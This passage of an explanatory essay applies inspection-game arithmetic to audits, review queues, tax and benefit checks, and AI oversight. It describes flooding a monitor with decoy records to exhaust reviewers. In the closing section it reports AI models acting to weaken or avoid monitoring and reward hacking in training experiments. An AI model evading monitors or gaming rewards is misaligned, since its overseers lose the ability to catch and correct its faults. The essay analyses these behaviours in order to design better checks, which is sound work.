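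Violators can also use up reviewers' time by submitting harmless records designed to trigger the monitor. Suppose they submit 9,000, so that the queue grows to 10,000 records with the same 80 faults. If reviewers read 1,000 at random, they reach 8 faults and recognise 4. The chance of catching a flagged fault falls from 50 to 5 percent, which is too low to deter someone who gains 1 if missed and loses 9 if caught. The extra false alarms may also tire reviewers or lead them to approve records out of habit.

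A queue can fill with false alarms even if nobody is trying to hide anything. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, wrote that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year were AI-generated junk. Only about 5 percent of all reports identified real vulnerabilities. The senders probably wanted the reward curl paid for valid reports, and its small team had to read the bad ones too. Limiting how many reports a newcomer can send would reduce the load but could delay someone who has found several real problems.

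### Auditing many people who adapt

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how an organisation should audit when many people respond to its policy. For example, an agency might audit benefit claims and penalise any false ones it finds. If more than one pattern of claims could be stable, the researchers assume that applicants settle on the one worst for the agency.

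In one of their examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for 2. Someone who falsely claims the higher payment pays a penalty of 4 if audited. If the audit probability is a, a false claim is worth 2 − 4a on average, while an honest claim by the same person is worth 1. Lying therefore stops being profitable when a reaches 25 percent.

The agency should go slightly above 25 percent, because at exactly 25 percent applicants who qualify for the lower payment have no reason to prefer honesty. In the worst case they all lie, and the agency's net benefit is 0.25 per applicant. Just above 25 percent they are all honest, and the net benefit jumps to almost 1.875.

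The researchers compare two kinds of policy. A *non-adaptive* agency fixes its audit rates before any claims arrive. An *adaptive* agency announces a rule that sets the rates based on how many people claim each payment. It could, for example, threaten to audit everyone if suspiciously many people claim the higher payment.

Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, when the agency can do any number of audits but pays for each one, it gains no advantage by adapting its audit rates. One assumption is that there are so many applicants that a single claim doesn't noticeably change the totals. Each applicant then responds only to the audit rates that end up applying, which the agency could have announced from the start.

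Threats could still help an adaptive agency prevent a bad pattern of claims. But the researchers also assume that, from one payment level to the next, penalties rise by no more in percentage terms than payments do, as when the penalty equals the payment plus a fixed fee. Under this assumption, fixed rates set just above the critical levels prevent bad patterns almost as well as threats would.

When the budget is limited, the researchers study only adaptive policies, because a plan fixed in advance may set aside more audits for a payment than there are people who claim it. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the example above and the agency can afford 200 audits. If only the 500 who qualify claim the higher payment, the agency can audit 40 percent of those claims, which is enough to deter lying. If all 1,000 claim it, the agency can audit only 20 percent, which is too few. Either pattern can persist,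 and the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out the second. Each liar lowers the others' chance of being audited, much as decoys in a review queue do, but the liars don't have to coordinate.

Unlike in the basic inspection game, raising penalties can only help the agency in this model, because the agency commits to its policy. The model assumes that every audit reveals the truth, and the researchers leave imperfect audits for future work. If auditors in the example recognised only half of the false claims they audited, the critical audit rate would double to 50 percent, and the agency would need more than 500 audits.

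### Secret criteria and the burden of random checks

The IRS keeps its audit-selection criteria secret so that people can't use them to avoid detection, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the criteria are unfair or out of date. The criteria may not stay secret either, since people can learn from experience, as Chile's fish vendors did, or obtain a leaked list.

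The case for keeping the timing of checks secret is stronger, because honest people rarely need to know when one will happen. A regulator can publish the rules, the penalties and the overall chance of a check without revealing who is next. The risk deters people only if they know it is real, so complete secrecy could weaken deterrence.

Random checks are hard to predict but fall mostly on innocent people. In the running example, a random check of one record in five would cover 20,000 records, of which 19,980 are clean. The checks in Rajasthan also burdened mostly sober drivers, though they were not fully random because officers chose which vehicles to stop. Police stopped about 106 vehicles per checkpoint and caught an average of 1.89 drunk drivers, or one for every 56 stops. A low catch rate can also mean that checks are working, because deterrence leaves fewer offenders to catch.

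Higher penalties reduce the number of checks needed but make each mistake more harmful. Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm violations in 1 percent of the clean records they read. With a penalty of 9 and 20,000 checks, about 200 innocent people would lose 9 each. With a penalty of 99, the team would need only 2,000 checks, and about 20 innocent people would lose 99 each. Total wrongful penalties would rise slightly, from about 1,800 to about 1,980.

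Regulators can also try to reduce the gain from breaking the rule. In Chile, a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake in September cut the share of stalls selling it by about 13 percentage points, without requiring anyone to search a stall. Inspections without a campaign had the same estimated effect, though both estimates were imprecise.

### Systems that don't weigh penalties

Developers and outside evaluators have observed AI models acting to weaken or avoid monitoring. The inspection game may still describe these models poorly, because a fine doesn't deter them and they may not weigh the chance of getting caught against any other loss.

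The same arithmetic can apply during training, because behaviour that earns more reward tends to become more common whether or not the model weighs its options. In the earlier reward-hacking experiments, under the heavier penalty, a hack earned 3 more than an honest failure if it went unnoticed and 3 less if caught. Hacking would therefore stop earning more than honest failure, on average, once checks caught half of the hacks. If a caught hack counted as an ordinary failure, p would be zero and checks would have to catch every hack to remove the advantage. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the training method compared answers within groups, but it fits the finding that hacking persisted without the heavier penalty.

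Once a model is in use, catching it misbehaving may stop a harmful action or lead its developers to fix the problem, but won't necessarily deter it from misbehaving again. Its overseers therefore shouldn't assume that a higher chance of detection will reduce the number of faults. Unpredictable checks are still worthwhile, because a model might evade predictable ones. Even if it doesn't, faults may build up wherever nobody looks, since developers can only fix the ones they know about. Penalties can, however, influence the companies that build and run the models, because those companies have money and a reputation to lose.
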